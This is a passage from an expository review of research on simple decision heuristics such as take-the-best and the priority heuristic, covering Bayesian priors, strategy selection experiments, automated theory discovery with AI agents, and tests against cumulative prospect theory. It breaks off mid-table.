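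The procedure uses the training data twice, first to build the prior and then to fit the weights, which can make a model overconfident. Splitting the training data between the two steps gave similar results on the twenty data sets. The procedure also does not specify which heuristic to use as the prior. With plenty of data, a researcher can test the candidates on part of the sample, but Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit that this may be impossible when data are scarce, which is when the prior matters most.

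### Uncertainty about the cue order

A prior can also express uncertainty about the order and directions of the cues in take-the-best. Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, start by treating all cue orders as equally likely, and likewise both directions of each cue. They add an error rate ε between 0 and ½. For a given order and set of directions, the answer that take-the-best predicts has probability 1 − ε and the other answer has probability ε. If no cue differs between the options, each answer has probability ½.

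The training data make some cue orders and directions more probable than others, and the model averages its predictions over all of them. Nine cues give 9! × 2⁹ combinations, or about 186 million, so Peltola and colleagues sample combinations when there are too many to list.

Giving both directions of a cue equal prior probability can still lead to overfitting. For the seven pairs, the basic model gives a 78% probability that the second cue points the wrong way, because reversing that cue and checking it after the first fits all seven answers. Classic take-the-best sets each cue's direction from its overall record, which keeps the second cue the right way round. The model also allows a prior that favours the expected direction, which would fix the problem.

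On data about homelessness, professors' salaries, city populations and cars' fuel consumption, the probabilistic version predicted about as well as classic take-the-best, or better. It was also more accurate than logistic regression on all but the fuel data, where regression was more accurate except with the smallest training set. The fuel cues were continuous, so almost any two cars differed on the first one. Letting the model learn how large a difference had to be to count improved its accuracy considerably on the fuel data, but lowered it slightly for homelessness and salaries.

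### Is it ever best to ignore information?

Gigerenzer and Brighton concluded that, because of less-is-more effects, minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if these took no effort. Parpart and colleagues reject this conclusion. They argue that heuristics predict well because they act as strong priors that roughly suit the environment, and that a learner with the right prior would do better to give the extra information a small weight than to discard it.

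*Statistical foundations of ecological rationality* (Brighton, 2020) counters that rewriting a heuristic as a probabilistic model does not settle the debate. A Bayesian learner is guaranteed to use information optimally only if the prior and the rest of the model are correct. In many real problems, nobody knows what process generates the data, or whether a stable one exists. Researchers can then show that one method predicts better than another, but not that any method is optimal.

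Brighton describes a burglar in Baltimore County who committed 15 burglaries while living in one home. One method predicts that the burglar lives at the average position of the crimes. Another maps the probability of the home being at each location, using the finding that burglars commit fewer crimes further from home. With all 15 crime locations, the map's prediction was almost exact, while the average was about 1.5 kilometres off. With random samples of fewer than nine crimes, the average was closer than the map's prediction, even though its assumption was wrong for this burglar.

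This is a good objection to the phrase "never optimal", which depends on a condition that nobody can check for school dropout rates or house prices, but it is much weaker against the simulations. Parpart and colleagues did not know the true process behind the twenty data sets either, so they compared the models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is the kind of evidence Brighton asks for. Intermediate priors gave the most accurate predictions. The best remaining defence of the heuristics is practical, since the more accurate models needed a suitable penalty and more calculation.

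### A contest over the strength of the prior

These results also complicate the use of heuristics to predict people's choices. Take-the-best would predict every choice made by someone who weighs both cues with the θ = 5 weights of .70 and .27, because with only two cues, the one with the larger positive weight always decides the choice when they disagree.

Parpart and colleagues raise the possibility that heuristics fit people's behavior only because they closely mimic a more sophisticated strategy. Or the brain might use heuristics as an easily computed approximation to models it cannot compute. The mathematics does not distinguish between these accounts, because it covers only the answers and not the steps that lead to them.

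A researcher who fits a model to someone's choices also has to decide how strong a prior to use. The researcher can start from the heuristic and use the data to adjust its weights, rather than choose between a fixed rule and freely estimated weights.

Comparing a heuristic only with an unpenalized weighted model tests just the strongest and the weakest prior. If the heuristic predicts better, the strong prior was the better of the two for that amount of data, but a moderate one might have beaten both. The proofs cover linear models with simple cues, so they do not show that cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic belong to one family. For the models the proofs do cover, a fair comparison also needs a weighted model whose penalty the researcher sets using only the training choices.

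## Which rule will a person use? Strategy selection and the charge that the adaptive toolbox cannot be refuted

Gigerenzer and colleagues propose that people have an "adaptive toolbox" of several heuristics and select one that suits the task, rather than always using take-the-best. To predict someone's next choice, a researcher therefore has to know which rule the person will select. Psychologists began testing this around 2000, mostly with an invented stock market.

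Participants in these experiments judge which of two fictional companies has the more profitable shares. Each company has a few yes-or-no cues, such as whether it has financial reserves, and participants usually pay a small sum to see each cue. The main rival to take-the-best is the weighted additive rule. Someone who follows it multiplies each cue by its importance, adds up the results and picks the company with the higher total.

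### How to spot a take-the-best user

Researchers classify people by their choices or by their searches. To use choices, they look at pairs of companies for which the rules give different answers, and calculate which rule makes a person's answers most probable, allowing for slips. Suppose someone gives the take-the-best answer on six of eight such pairs, and people slip on 10% of their choices. These answers have a probability of .9⁶ × .1² under take-the-best and .9² × .1⁶ under the weighted additive rule. The first probability is 6,561 times the second but only 1.4 times the probability under coin-tossing, so this person may be using neither rule.

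Searches give more direct evidence. Anyone who buys cues out of order, or buys another after finding a difference, breaks take-the-best.

In experiments Arndt Bröder published in 2000, about 65% of participants chose as take-the-best predicts when information was expensive, but only about 15% did so when it was cheap or free. Newell and Shanks, in *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?* (2003), point out that Bröder told participants the cue validities and made them buy the cues in order of validity, which favoured take-the-best. They let their own participants search in any order. These participants practised on 60 pairs and then judged 120 more, paying 1p per cue.

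In the first experiment, half of the 16 participants earned 5p for each right answer and half earned 10p. The 5p group kept buying cues after finding one that differed between the options on 15% of trials, and the 10p group did so on 64%. But only one of the eight people in the 5p group followed take-the-best consistently. The others searched in a different order, bought extra cues or guessed without buying any.

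Newell and Shanks then made the task easier. In the second experiment they told people which cues were more useful, and in the third they also removed luck, so that the company with the better cues always won. *The importance of learning when making inferences* (Rieskamp, 2008) describes a similar experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks, with six cues and a 7p prize.

| Experiment | Conditions | Take-the-best users |
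|---|---|---|
| Bröder | expensive information, fixed order | about 65% |
| Bröder | cheap or free information | about 15% |
| Newell and Shanks, first | 5p prize, no hint about cue order | 1 of 8 |
| Newell and Shanks, second | 5p prize, hint about cue order | 4 of 12 |
| Newell and Shanks, third | 5p prize, hint, no luck | 11 of 24 |
| Newell, Weston and Shanks | 7p prize, six cues, hints | 11 of 24 |

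These shares come from different criteria, so small differences between them mean little. For the second and third experiments, the table counts people who searched in the right order and bought unnecessary cues on fewer than 20% of trials. Newell and Shanks report 75% for the third experiment, but that figure covers only the 16 people who searched in the right order and includes one who guessed on 86% of trials.

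Buying extra information greatly reduced some people's earnings in the third experiment. One participant bought all four cues every time and earned £0.75, while another, who was equally accurate, always stopped at the first cue that differed between the options and earned £3.47.

In the first two experiments, however, take-the-best was less profitable than guessing for people playing for 5p. Finding the first difference in every pair takes 208 purchases. Even with 80% of answers right, someone using take-the-best would earn £4.80 and spend £2.08, leaving £2.72, while guessing every time would earn about £3.00. Two people in the 5p group guessed on 68% and 81% of trials, which counts against take-the-best but was a sensible way to play.

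### Cost, memory and attention

People may buy fewer cues when cues are expensive because they dislike paying, not because they have found the better rule. Bröder and colleagues therefore kept the price of cues constant and varied each rule's payoff. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) reports that across 11 conditions, the share of take-the-best users rose with that rule's relative payoff, with a correlation of .83. In every condition, though, a significant share of people used the less profitable rule.

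Bröder and Schiffer (2003) tested whether people use simple rules to save mental effort. Half of their participants counted the nines in a stream of digits while making decisions in a task where take-the-best had a slightly higher payoff. Without the counting, 60% of participants used take-the-best, but with it only 26% did. If adding up cues were hard work, the counting should have pushed people towards take-the-best. Bröder and Newell conclude that the hard part was working out which rule had the higher payoff.

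In another series of experiments, Bröder and Schiffer had people learn details about suspects in an invented crime and later judge from memory which suspect was more likely to be guilty. Take-the-best was much more common here than when the cues were on a screen, and in this task a distracting second job made it even more common. Retrieving a fact takes effort, so people have a reason to stop early. Pictures of the suspects made retrieval easier and reduced the effect.

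The results for cues shown on a screen are less uniform than this contrast suggests. Pachur (2022) reviewed studies in which people could see all the information and found very mixed results, including widespread use of rules that ignore some of it.

### A rule for every choice

Researchers can classify someone who buys one cue as a take-the-best user and someone who buys every cue as a weighted additive user. Someone who does neither might be using a rule that nobody has written down yet. If researchers can add that rule afterwards, the toolbox hypothesis is compatible with any behavior. Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2013), in *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*, call this problem "strategy sprawl". They trace the complaint that toolbox models are hard to falsify to several critics, including Newell in 2005 and Dougherty and colleagues in 2008. Andreas Glöckner and colleagues also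 objected that a toolbox has unlimited space for new strategies.

Adding rules improves the fit even when a person chooses at random. Suppose someone makes each of ten choices by tossing a coin, and a researcher assigns them the rule that matches the most choices. The rules' predictions are unrelated to one another. The table gives the average number of matches for the assigned rule.

| Rules available | Matches in the ten choices | Matches in the next ten |
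|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 7.7 | 5.0 |

A set of 1,024 rules, one for each possible sequence of ten answers, always fits perfectly but does not help predict the next ten choices. Each rule may be very simple and have no free parameters. The flexibility comes from choosing among them after seeing the data.

The list of rules can also change the conclusions of a real experiment. In 2006 Bröder and Schiffer changed the payoffs halfway through, so that participants who had done best by weighing all the cues would now do better with take-the-best. They found no switch to take-the-best. Rieskamp reanalysed the data with a shorter list, containing only take-the-best and one weighted additive rule, and classified 65% of the same participants as take-the-best users after the change.

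The charge that the adaptive toolbox cannot be refuted is fair if the theory claims only that people have many heuristics and choose suitable ones. It does not apply to take-the-best, since Newell and Shanks were able to show that people violate it. Nor does it apply to a fixed list of rules if the theory states how people choose among them.

### Learning which rule pays

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed such a way of choosing, called strategy selection learning. A person starts with some expectation of how well each rule will do. The chance of selecting a rule is its share of the total:

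Pₜ(i) = qₜ(i) / Σⱼ qₜ(j)

Here qₜ(i) is the expectation for rule i on trial t. The starting values are

q₁(i) = r × w × bᵢ

where r is the payoff for a right answer and bᵢ is the person's initial preference for the rule. The bᵢ add up to 1. A larger w makes the starting preferences harder to change. After each trial, the rule that the person used gains the payoff it produced:

qₜ₊₁(i) = qₜ(i) + payoff

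Nobody can observe which rule a person used, so the model credits the payoff to the rule that matches the choice. If both rules match, the model divides the payoff between them in proportion to their current probabilities.

Rieskamp fitted this model to the choices of the 24 people in the experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks. The average w was 18, and the average initial preference was .41 for take-the-best and .59 for the weighted additive rule. With a 7p prize, take-the-best starts at 7 × 18 × .41 = 51.7 and the weighted additive rule at 74.3. The table shows how these numbers change over four invented trials, ignoring the cost of buying cues.

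| Event | Take-the-best | Weighted additive | Chance of take-the-best next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 51.7 | 74.3 | .41 |
| Follows take-the-best, right | 58.7 | 74.3 | .44 |
| Follows weighted additive, wrong | 58.7 | 74.3 | .44 |
| Follows take-the-best, right | 65.7 | 74.3 | .47 |
| Both rules agree, right | 68.9 | 78.1 | .47 |

The model also includes an error rate, which averaged .18. If the rules disagree on the first trial, the chance that the person picks take-the-best's option is .41 × .82 + .59 × .18, or .44.

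This model can be refuted because it predicts that people will drift towards the most successful rule and be slow to abandon one that has worked well for a long time. In the four studies by Rieskamp and Otto, the most successful rule predicted people's choices best after enough practice. Their model also predicted choices more accurately than three extended versions of it and a rival model in which people compare each case with ones they remember.

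The experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks adds evidence that people learn which rule to use rather than work it out beforehand. Anyone who bought all six cues would keep at most 1p of the 7p prize, while guessing would earn 3.5p on average, so people who weighed costs and benefits from the start should have bought few cues. But the weighted additive rule predicted early choices better than take-the-best, which became the better predictor only later.

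On average, the fitted model gave a probability of .71 to the option the person chose, compared with .50 for a coin toss. This figure measures fit, because Rieskamp estimated three numbers for each person from the same choices.

The model did less well when the payoffs changed. After 80 trials in which take-the-best had the highest payoff, Bröder and Schiffer's participants moved only slowly towards weighing all the cues, but the model predicted an even slower change. Rieskamp calculated that it would have needed about 100 more trials to favour the better rule. He then revised the model so that the influence of old payoffs shrank by a fixed proportion on each trial. The new predictions followed the change more closely, but the extra parameter improved the fit enough to justify adding it for only 30 of 120 people.

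Strategy selection learning therefore limits how people can switch between rules, but doesn't specify which rules they have to choose from. Both of Rieskamp's reanalyses assumed just two.

### A penalty for every extra rule

Scheibehenne and colleagues address the length of the list. They treat a toolbox with two rules as a mixture:

P(choice) = m × P(choice | take-the-best) + (1 − m) × P(choice | weighted additive)

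The person uses take-the-best with probability m. If researchers choose the value of m that best fits the observed choices, the toolbox can never fit worse than take-the-best alone, because m = 1 gives the same predictions. Scheibehenne and colleagues instead average the probability of the data over all possible values of m. A toolbox that could fit almost any pattern of choices gives only a modest probability to each one. The ratio of two models' averages is the Bayes factor.

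Suppose the rules disagree on ten pairs, the slip rate is fixed at 10%, and every value of m is equally likely beforehand.

| Choices that match take-the-best | Better model | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | take-the-best alone | 9.8 |
| 8 of 10 | take-the-best alone | 1.9 |
| 7 of 10 | toolbox | 1.9 |
| 6 of 10 | toolbox | 10 |

Two deviations out of ten do not justify a second rule, but four do. Scheibehenne and colleagues also estimate the slip rate, which makes the models harder to tell apart. In their simulations, 80 error-free choices by a person with a single rule gave a Bayes factor of 40 for that rule. The Bayes factor fell to 4 when the person chose at random half the time.

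They applied the test to the last 48 choices of 40 people from one of Rieskamp and Otto's experiments. Feedback had rewarded take-the-best for 20 of these people, and the toolbox described 16 of them better than take-the-best alone did. For the other 20, feedback had rewarded the weighted additive rule, and that rule alone described 14 of them better than the toolbox did.

A toolbox model can therefore lose, and for these 14 people it did. This answers the charge that the toolbox cannot be refuted, provided researchers specify its contents before the test. But the Bayes factor compares only the models researchers include. When the toolbox wins, the person may be switching between two rules or following a single process that neither rule describes. The mixture also does not predict when someone will use each rule, because researchers estimate m from the same choices the mixture is meant to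 explain.

### One process with an adjustable threshold

In *Re-visions of rationality?*, Newell (2005) proposed replacing the collection of heuristics with a single integrated model. In an evidence accumulation model, a person looks up cues one at a time, keeps a running total of the evidence for each option, and stops when one option's lead is large enough. People differ in how large a lead they require.

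The four cues in Newell and Shanks's experiments had validities of .80, .75, .70 and .69. A common measure of a cue's strength is the logarithm of its odds of being right, ln(v/(1 − v)), which gives 1.39, 1.10, .85 and .80. Suppose company A is better on the first cue and B on the other three. A person with a threshold of .5 stops after the first cue and chooses A, as take-the-best predicts. A person with a threshold of 3 continues. A's lead falls from 1.39 to .29, and then B leads by .56 and finally by 1.36. With no cues left, this person chooses B, as the weighted additive rule predicts.

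Any threshold below .80 makes this process identical to take-the-best, because a difference on even the weakest cue stops the search. A person with a threshold of 1.2 would stop after a difference on the first cue but continue after a difference on the second alone. Neither take-the-best nor a full weighted sum produces this pattern. A person who switched between the two rules at random would only sometimes stop at the second cue.

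Bröder and Newell report that a unified model of this kind beat the separate rules in a 2007 study, even after a penalty for its greater complexity. But they acknowledge that existing data could not decide between the two accounts, because a researcher can usually redescribe a change of rule as a change of threshold. The accumulation model also has a version of the toolbox's problem, because it has to explain what sets the threshold if the threshold may differ between people and tasks.

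Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch proposed a different single process, parallel constraint satisfaction. It represents cues and options as connected points in a network. Activation flows back and forth between them until the network settles, and the person chooses the option with the higher activation. Cues that support the leading option gain weight during the decision. The network takes longer to settle when the cues conflict.

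Decision times help to separate this account from step-by-step search. Bröder and Wolfgang Gaissmaier reanalysed experiments in which people had to remember the cues. People whose choices fitted take-the-best took longer when they would have had to retrieve more cues before finding one on which the options differed. The number of cues explained their times better than the difficulty of the decision did. This is good evidence that people search memory step by step, but not that they do so when they can see all the cues at once.

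### Automated searches for a better theory

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, an AI system used to look for rivals to the familiar rules. Its agents, which are based on a language model, start from two theories written as computer programs. The agents design experiments for which the theories predict different choices, recruit people online, compare the results with simulated choices from each theory, and rewrite the weaker theory. Participants choose between two products using ratings from experts whose reliability they know.

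The first search with human participants started from take-the-best and the weighted additive rule and included ten experiments with 250 people. The winning theory is a weighted sum in which each cue's weight is its validity raised to a power that differs between people. With validities of .9, .8, .7 and .6, a power of 0 gives equal weights, as in tallying, and a power of 1 gives the weighted additive rule. A power of 5 gives weights of .59, .33, .17 and .08, which are noncompensatory, so the theory makes the same choices as take-the-best.

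The other surviving theory was a small toolbox in which people switch at random between take-the-best and a weighted sum. Jagadish and colleagues scored the theories by the squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing each option. Over the ten experiments, the error was .010 for the adjustable weights and .048 for the toolbox. These experiments had shaped both theories, so the team also tested the adjustable weights on an older study that the search had not used. The error there was .038, compared with .054 for the weighted additive rule, .076 for take-the-best and .078 for tallying.

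This comparison counts more against take-the-best than against the toolbox idea. The score is based on whole groups' choices, and if some people in a group use take-the-best and others tally, the group's choices will not match either rule. The adjustable weights allow for such differences, while each fixed rule assumes that everybody does the same thing. The toolbox's worse score in the ten experiments is more damaging, but only to that particular toolbox.

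A second search used ratings on a scale instead of yes-or-no cues and started from take-the-best and tallying. AutoCog dropped both rules within two cycles. It ended with two theories, each with an error of .018, compared with an average of .138 for the starting rules. Jagadish and colleagues preferred the one in which higher ratings add less and less value, partly because the other often predicted an even split.

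They then registered their predictions and tested it on new people. When one product had a one-point advantage low on the scale and the other had an equal advantage high on it, people chose the first 58% of the time. On pairs designed to separate the theories, choices matched the new theory more often than they matched take-the-best, tallying or the weighted additive rule. Evidence for a third prediction was weak. Moving both products' ratings up the scale should have weakened people's preferences, but the share choosing the favoured product fell only from 77.4% to 74.5%.

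AutoCog ran for five cycles in each search with human participants, which may be too few to find an unfamiliar rule. In tests on simulated people, it recovered take-the-best, tallying and the weighted additive rule well when the choices contained no noise. It needed 20 cycles to approach the behavior of simulated people who used only one cue.

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, ran a longer search of 25 cycles, replacing human participants with Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. They then tested the resulting theories on the ten human experiments with scaled ratings. The better theory had an error of .021, close to the .018 of the theories AutoCog had developed from those same experiments. Take-the-best had an error of .110 and tallying .161.

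In this theory, people check the cues in order of validity, as in take-the-best, but are more likely to stop at a cue on which the products differ a lot. If they check every cue without stopping, they choose by a weighted sum. The theory changes take-the-best's stopping rule, which many of Newell and Shanks's participants had broken even when they searched in the right order.

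## The priority heuristic against cumulative prospect theory

Brandstätter and colleagues modeled the priority heuristic, their lexicographic rule for choosing between gambles, on take-the-best. In 2006 they reported that it predicted people's choices better than cumulative prospect theory (CPT). Critics began publishing retests within two years, and most of the results went against the heuristic.

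### The rule in full

Suppose two gambles have two outcomes each and neither can lose money. Someone who uses the priority heuristic takes up to three steps:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower probability.
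3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

The person rounds a tenth of the top prize to the nearest "prominent number". Prominent numbers are the powers of ten, their halves and their doubles (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and so on). If the top prize is 4,000, a tenth is 400, which rounds to 500.

For losses, the steps are the same, but the person prefers the smaller minimum loss, then the higher probability of that minimum, then the smaller maximum loss. In 1996, Jeffrey Rachlinski asked law students whether they would settle a lawsuit or go to trial. The plaintiff could accept 200,000 or take an even chance of winning 400,000 or nothing at trial, while the defendant could pay 200,000 or take an even chance of losing 400,000 or nothing. Most plaintiffs settled and most defendants went to trial. The heuristic predicts both choices at the first step, where the threshold is 50,000.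 The minimum is 200,000 for settling and 0 for going to trial, so the plaintiff, who prefers the larger minimum gain, should settle, and the defendant, who prefers the smaller minimum loss, should go to trial.

If the gambles have more than two outcomes, the maximum gains must also differ by a tenth to decide the choice, and the probability of the maximum gain becomes a fourth step. The person ignores the outcomes between the minimum and maximum. If a gamble mixes gains and losses, the person starts with the worst outcomes and uses a tenth of the largest amount, whether gain or loss, as the threshold.

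Brandstätter and colleagues do not apply the heuristic to pairs in which one gamble dominates the other, or to "easy" pairs, in which one expected value is far above the other.

They chose the order of the steps by elimination. Four reasons (two outcomes and two probabilities) have 24 possible orders, but the two probabilities add up to one, which leaves three reasons and six orders. Earlier studies suggested that outcomes matter more than probabilities, and people are usually cautious about gains, which suggested starting with the minimum. They used an experiment with 41 students to choose between the last two orders. For example, 88% preferred a .50 chance of 500 to a .10 chance of 2,500, so they put the probability second.

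### Allais's choices and a cycle

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published two choices that became the best-known evidence against expected utility theory:

| | Option | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A: 100 million for sure | B: 500 million at .10, 100 million at .89, nothing at .01 |
| Second choice | C: 100 million at .11, otherwise nothing | D: 500 million at .10, otherwise nothing |

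Most people choose A and D. Under expected utility theory, with amounts in millions, preferring A to B means that

u(100) > .10u(500) + .89u(100) + .01u(0)

Subtracting .89u(100) from both sides and adding .89u(0) gives

.11u(100) + .89u(0) > .10u(500) + .90u(0)

This says that C is better than D, so no utility function allows both majority choices.

The priority heuristic predicts both choices. In the first, the minimum gains differ by 100 million, which exceeds the threshold of 50 million, so the person takes A. In the second, both minimum gains are zero and their probabilities, .89 and .90, are too close to settle the choice, so the person compares the maximum gains and takes D.

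CPT can also produce this pattern, but only with suitable parameters. With the 1992 medians, B is worth 1.49 times as much as A, so the theory wrongly predicts B in the first choice. Lowering the exponent of the value function from .88 to .2 makes it predict A and D. The 1992 medians were estimated from choices involving much smaller sums, so their failure with hundreds of millions is weak evidence against the theory. Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer raise a broader problem, citing a 2002 analysis in which Neilson and Stowe found that no published set of CPT parameters could account for the Allais choices and the purchase of lottery tickets and insurance together.

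No parameters allow CPT to produce a cycle of preferences. Amos Tversky reported one in 1969, using five gambles with one prize each:

| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | .29 |
| B | 4.75 | .33 |
| C | 4.50 | .38 |
| D | 4.25 | .42 |
| E | 4.00 | .46 |

Participants chose A over B 65% of the time, B over C 73%, C over D 73% and D over E 75%, but they chose E over A 63% of the time. CPT cannot predict this cycle because it ranks gambles by giving each a single value. The priority heuristic can. The probabilities of neighbouring gambles differ by only 4 or 5 percentage points, so it predicts that people will choose the larger prize. Between A and E the difference is 17 points, so it predicts that they will choose the better chance of winning. The heuristic correctly predicts the majority choice in nine of the ten possible pairs, missing only A against D, where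 participants split 51% to 49%.

This advantage is smaller than it looks. Voting theorists have long known that majority choices can form a cycle even when every individual ranks the options consistently. Birnbaum (2008), in *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic*, reports that cycles have been rare in analyses that separate people's real preferences from their errors.

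### Four contests

Brandstätter and colleagues then tested the heuristic on 260 problems from other people's research. They compared it with CPT, ten older heuristics, and two other models that, like CPT, weigh outcomes by probabilities.

Security-potential/aspiration theory, developed by Lola Lopes, has six parameters and combines two criteria. One is a weighted sum in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the gamble's outcomes. The other is the probability of reaching a target amount.

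Michael Birnbaum's transfer-of-attention-exchange model, or TAX, has three parameters. It treats each possible outcome of a gamble as a "branch" with a weight that depends on its probability, then shifts part of the weight from better branches to worse ones. The value of the gamble is the weighted average of its prizes.

The first contest used 14 problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory. The second used 90 pairs of five-outcome lotteries from a 1999 study by Lopes and Gregg Oden. The third used 56 gambles from the 1992 paper on CPT, for which Tversky and Kahneman had measured the sure amount that people found as attractive as each gamble. Brandstätter and colleagues used these amounts to infer whether people would prefer the gamble or its expected value in cash. The fourth used 100 pairs that Ido Erev and colleagues had generated at random, with prizes from 1 to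 100 points.

To avoid overfitting, Brandstätter and colleagues tested CPT with three sets of parameters, from the 1992 paper, from Lopes and Oden, and from Erev and colleagues, and used each set only to predict choices on problems from other studies. The table gives the percentage of majority choices that each model predicted. The last column shows how well CPT fitted the choices when its parameters were estimated from the same problems.

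| Problems | Priority heuristic | CPT, each borrowed set | CPT, average | Security-potential/aspiration | TAX | CPT, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 from 1979 | 100 | 50, 64, 71 | 64 | 36 | 71 | – |
| 90 five-outcome pairs | 87 | 67, 87 | 73 | – | 63 | 87 |
| 56 from 1992 | 89 | 75, 80 | 79 | 73 | – | 91 |
| 100 random pairs | 85 | 75, 89 | 82 | 88 | 74 | 99 |
| All 260 | 87 | | 77 | 79 | 69 | |

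The heuristic's results are most impressive in the second and fourth contests. In the second, it matched CPT's best score even though its user ignores the three middle outcomes of every five-outcome lottery. In the fourth, it predicted 85% of choices between random pairs, even though almost every minimum gain was zero and so the first step hardly ever decided the choice.

The random pairs also revealed a weakness in the heuristic. In one pair, people chose between a .74 chance of winning 88 and a .86 chance of winning 19. The chances of winning nothing are .26 and .14, so the heuristic predicts that people will choose the second gamble, but most sensibly chose the first. To find out how common such failures are, Brandstätter and colleagues took 450 problems from Barbara Mellers and colleagues and divided them into four groups by the ratio of the larger expected value to the smaller.

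In the group with nearly equal expected values, the priority heuristic beat the three weighting models by 16 to 40 percentage points. It still led when the average ratio between expected values was 1.8, but fell behind at 2.6 and was barely better than chance at 5.8. Plain expected value, which has no parameters, predicted about as well as the best of the three models when the ratios were large. Brandstätter and colleagues concluded that people use the heuristic for hard choices, meaning those with a ratio of up to about two.

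### Majorities, borrowed parameters and familiar problems

A model can predict every majority choice and still be wrong about many individual choices. In the 14 problems from 1979, an average of about 78% of people chose the majority option, so a model that predicted all 14 majorities was wrong about more than a fifth of the individual choices. Predicting a 51% majority also counts the same as predicting a 90% majority.

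The heuristic does not directly predict the size of the majority, but Brandstätter and colleagues suggested that it should be larger when people can stop at an earlier reason. This held in the 1979 problems, where the average majority was 85% when the first reason decided the choice, 83% for the second and 72% for the third.

Brandstätter and colleagues put CPT at a greater disadvantage than a normal holdout test would have, because they used parameters estimated in other experiments, with different participants and stakes. This is a fair test of whether one set of parameters works everywhere, and evidently one set does not. CPT with the 1992 median parameters and CPT with Erev's parameters made the same prediction on only 60% of the problems, while CPT with Erev's parameters matched the priority heuristic on 89%.

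In the fourth contest, Erev's problems involved only gains, so CPT needed just two parameters, and with them it fitted 99 of the 100 majority choices. Two parameters can overfit 100 choices only slightly, so CPT would very probably have beaten the heuristic's 85% if the researchers had fitted it to half the pairs and tested it on the other half. Its drop to 75% or 89% with parameters borrowed from other experiments mostly reflects differences between the experiments.

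The choice of problems did not completely favour either side. Kahneman and Tversky designed the 1979 problems to show where expected utility fails, and none of the four sets was designed with the priority heuristic in mind. But the heuristic's inventors knew these failures well when they built it, and a rule that did not reproduce the famous effects would have had little chance of publication. Its score of 14 out of 14 is therefore closer to a good fit than to a prediction. The same is true of CPT. The random problems are better evidence because knowing the classic paradoxes would not have helped anyone shape a rule to fit them.

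Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer justify the fixed thresholds with earlier research and the decimal number system, but accept that other values might explain differences between individuals. The heuristic is simple because it assumes that everyone considers reasons in the same order and uses the same thresholds, and later tests cast doubt on this assumption.

### Birnbaum's split branches

Birnbaum, who had collected data on gambles for years, first checked the heuristic against old results. In several of these studies, it predicted fewer than half of the majority choices. In some problems, about 70% of undergraduates chose a dominated gamble, although the heuristic predicts that people will choose the dominant one.

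In their 2008 reply, as Birnbaum describes it, Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argued that many of these problems lay outside the heuristic's domain, because one gamble dominated the other or the expected values were too far apart. They suggested that other features trigger other heuristics. For example, people might add up the advantages of each gamble when two branches have the same probability. They also repeated part of one study whose expected values were close enough for the priority heuristic to apply, and it again predicted fewer than half of the majority choices they had selected.

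Birnbaum then designed problems that avoided all these exceptions. In one test, participants imagined drawing one of 100 tickets from an urn. The table shows the value of each urn under CPT with the 1992 medians, and under TAX with the parameters Birnbaum had used before. In that version of TAX, a branch with probability p starts with a weight of p^.7. When there are three branches, each branch passes a quarter of its weight to every branch with a worse prize.

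| Urn | Tickets | CPT | TAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, first pair | 60 win 92, 10 win 90, 30 win 7 | 50.9 | 49.6 |
| Safe, first pair | 80 win 66, 10 win 8, 10 win 7 | 42.7 | 27.4 |
| Risky, second pair | 70 win 92, 20 win 8, 10 win 7 | 51.2 | 32.8 |
| Safe, second pair | 70 win 66, 10 win 63, 20 win 7 | 42.3 | 39.4 |

The risky urn is slightly better in the second pair than in the first, and the safe urn is slightly worse. Anyone who takes the risky urn in the first pair should therefore take it in the second too, as CPT implies for any parameter values.

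The priority heuristic predicts that people will switch from the safe urn in the first pair to the risky urn in the second. The minimum prize is 7 in every urn, so they should choose the urn with the lower probability of that prize. That is the safe urn in the first pair (.10 against .30) and the risky urn in the second (.10 against .20).

TAX predicts the opposite switch. Splitting a good branch, such as 92 into 92 and 90, increases the total weight on good prizes, and splitting a bad branch increases the total weight on bad ones. The risky urn's good branch is split in the first pair and its bad branch in the second, so its value drops from 49.6 to 32.8 even though its tickets have improved.

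Each of 167 undergraduates chose twice from every pair, so Birnbaum could estimate how often they chose by mistake. After this correction, 90% preferred the risky urn in the first pair but only 34% did in the second. An estimated 62% truly had the preference pattern that TAX predicts and that both CPT and the priority heuristic rule out. In three similar tests the share was 36% to 44%, while at most 13% in any test had the pattern that the priority heuristic predicts. The heuristic predicted the majority's preference in one of the eight choices.

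In another test, one gamble offered 100 or 5 and the other offered 50 or 20, with the same probability of the better prize in both. The minimum gains differ by 15, which exceeds the threshold of 10, so the priority heuristic predicts that people will choose the second gamble whatever the probability. Only 24% of participants preferred that gamble when the chance of the better prize was .90, but 87% did when it was .10. The ratio of expected values never exceeded two. CPT and even expected utility can explain this result, because both give a prize more weight when it is more likely.

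Brandstätter and colleagues warned in 2006 that a researcher can always construct problems on which a given model fails. Birnbaum invented TAX and chose problems on which it would do well, so the share of wins is weak evidence about ordinary choices. But the interaction between prizes and probabilities is a basic consequence of weighing the two together and does not depend on an unusual design. The priority heuristic predicts no such interaction in any problem where the minimum gains determine the choice.

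### One reason or several?

People could make the choices that the heuristic predicts without using it, because the gamble with the better decisive reason is often better in other ways too. Hilbig (2008), in *One-reason decision making in risky choice?*, separated these possibilities. Compare two pairs of gambles:

| | Heuristic's choice | Alternative |
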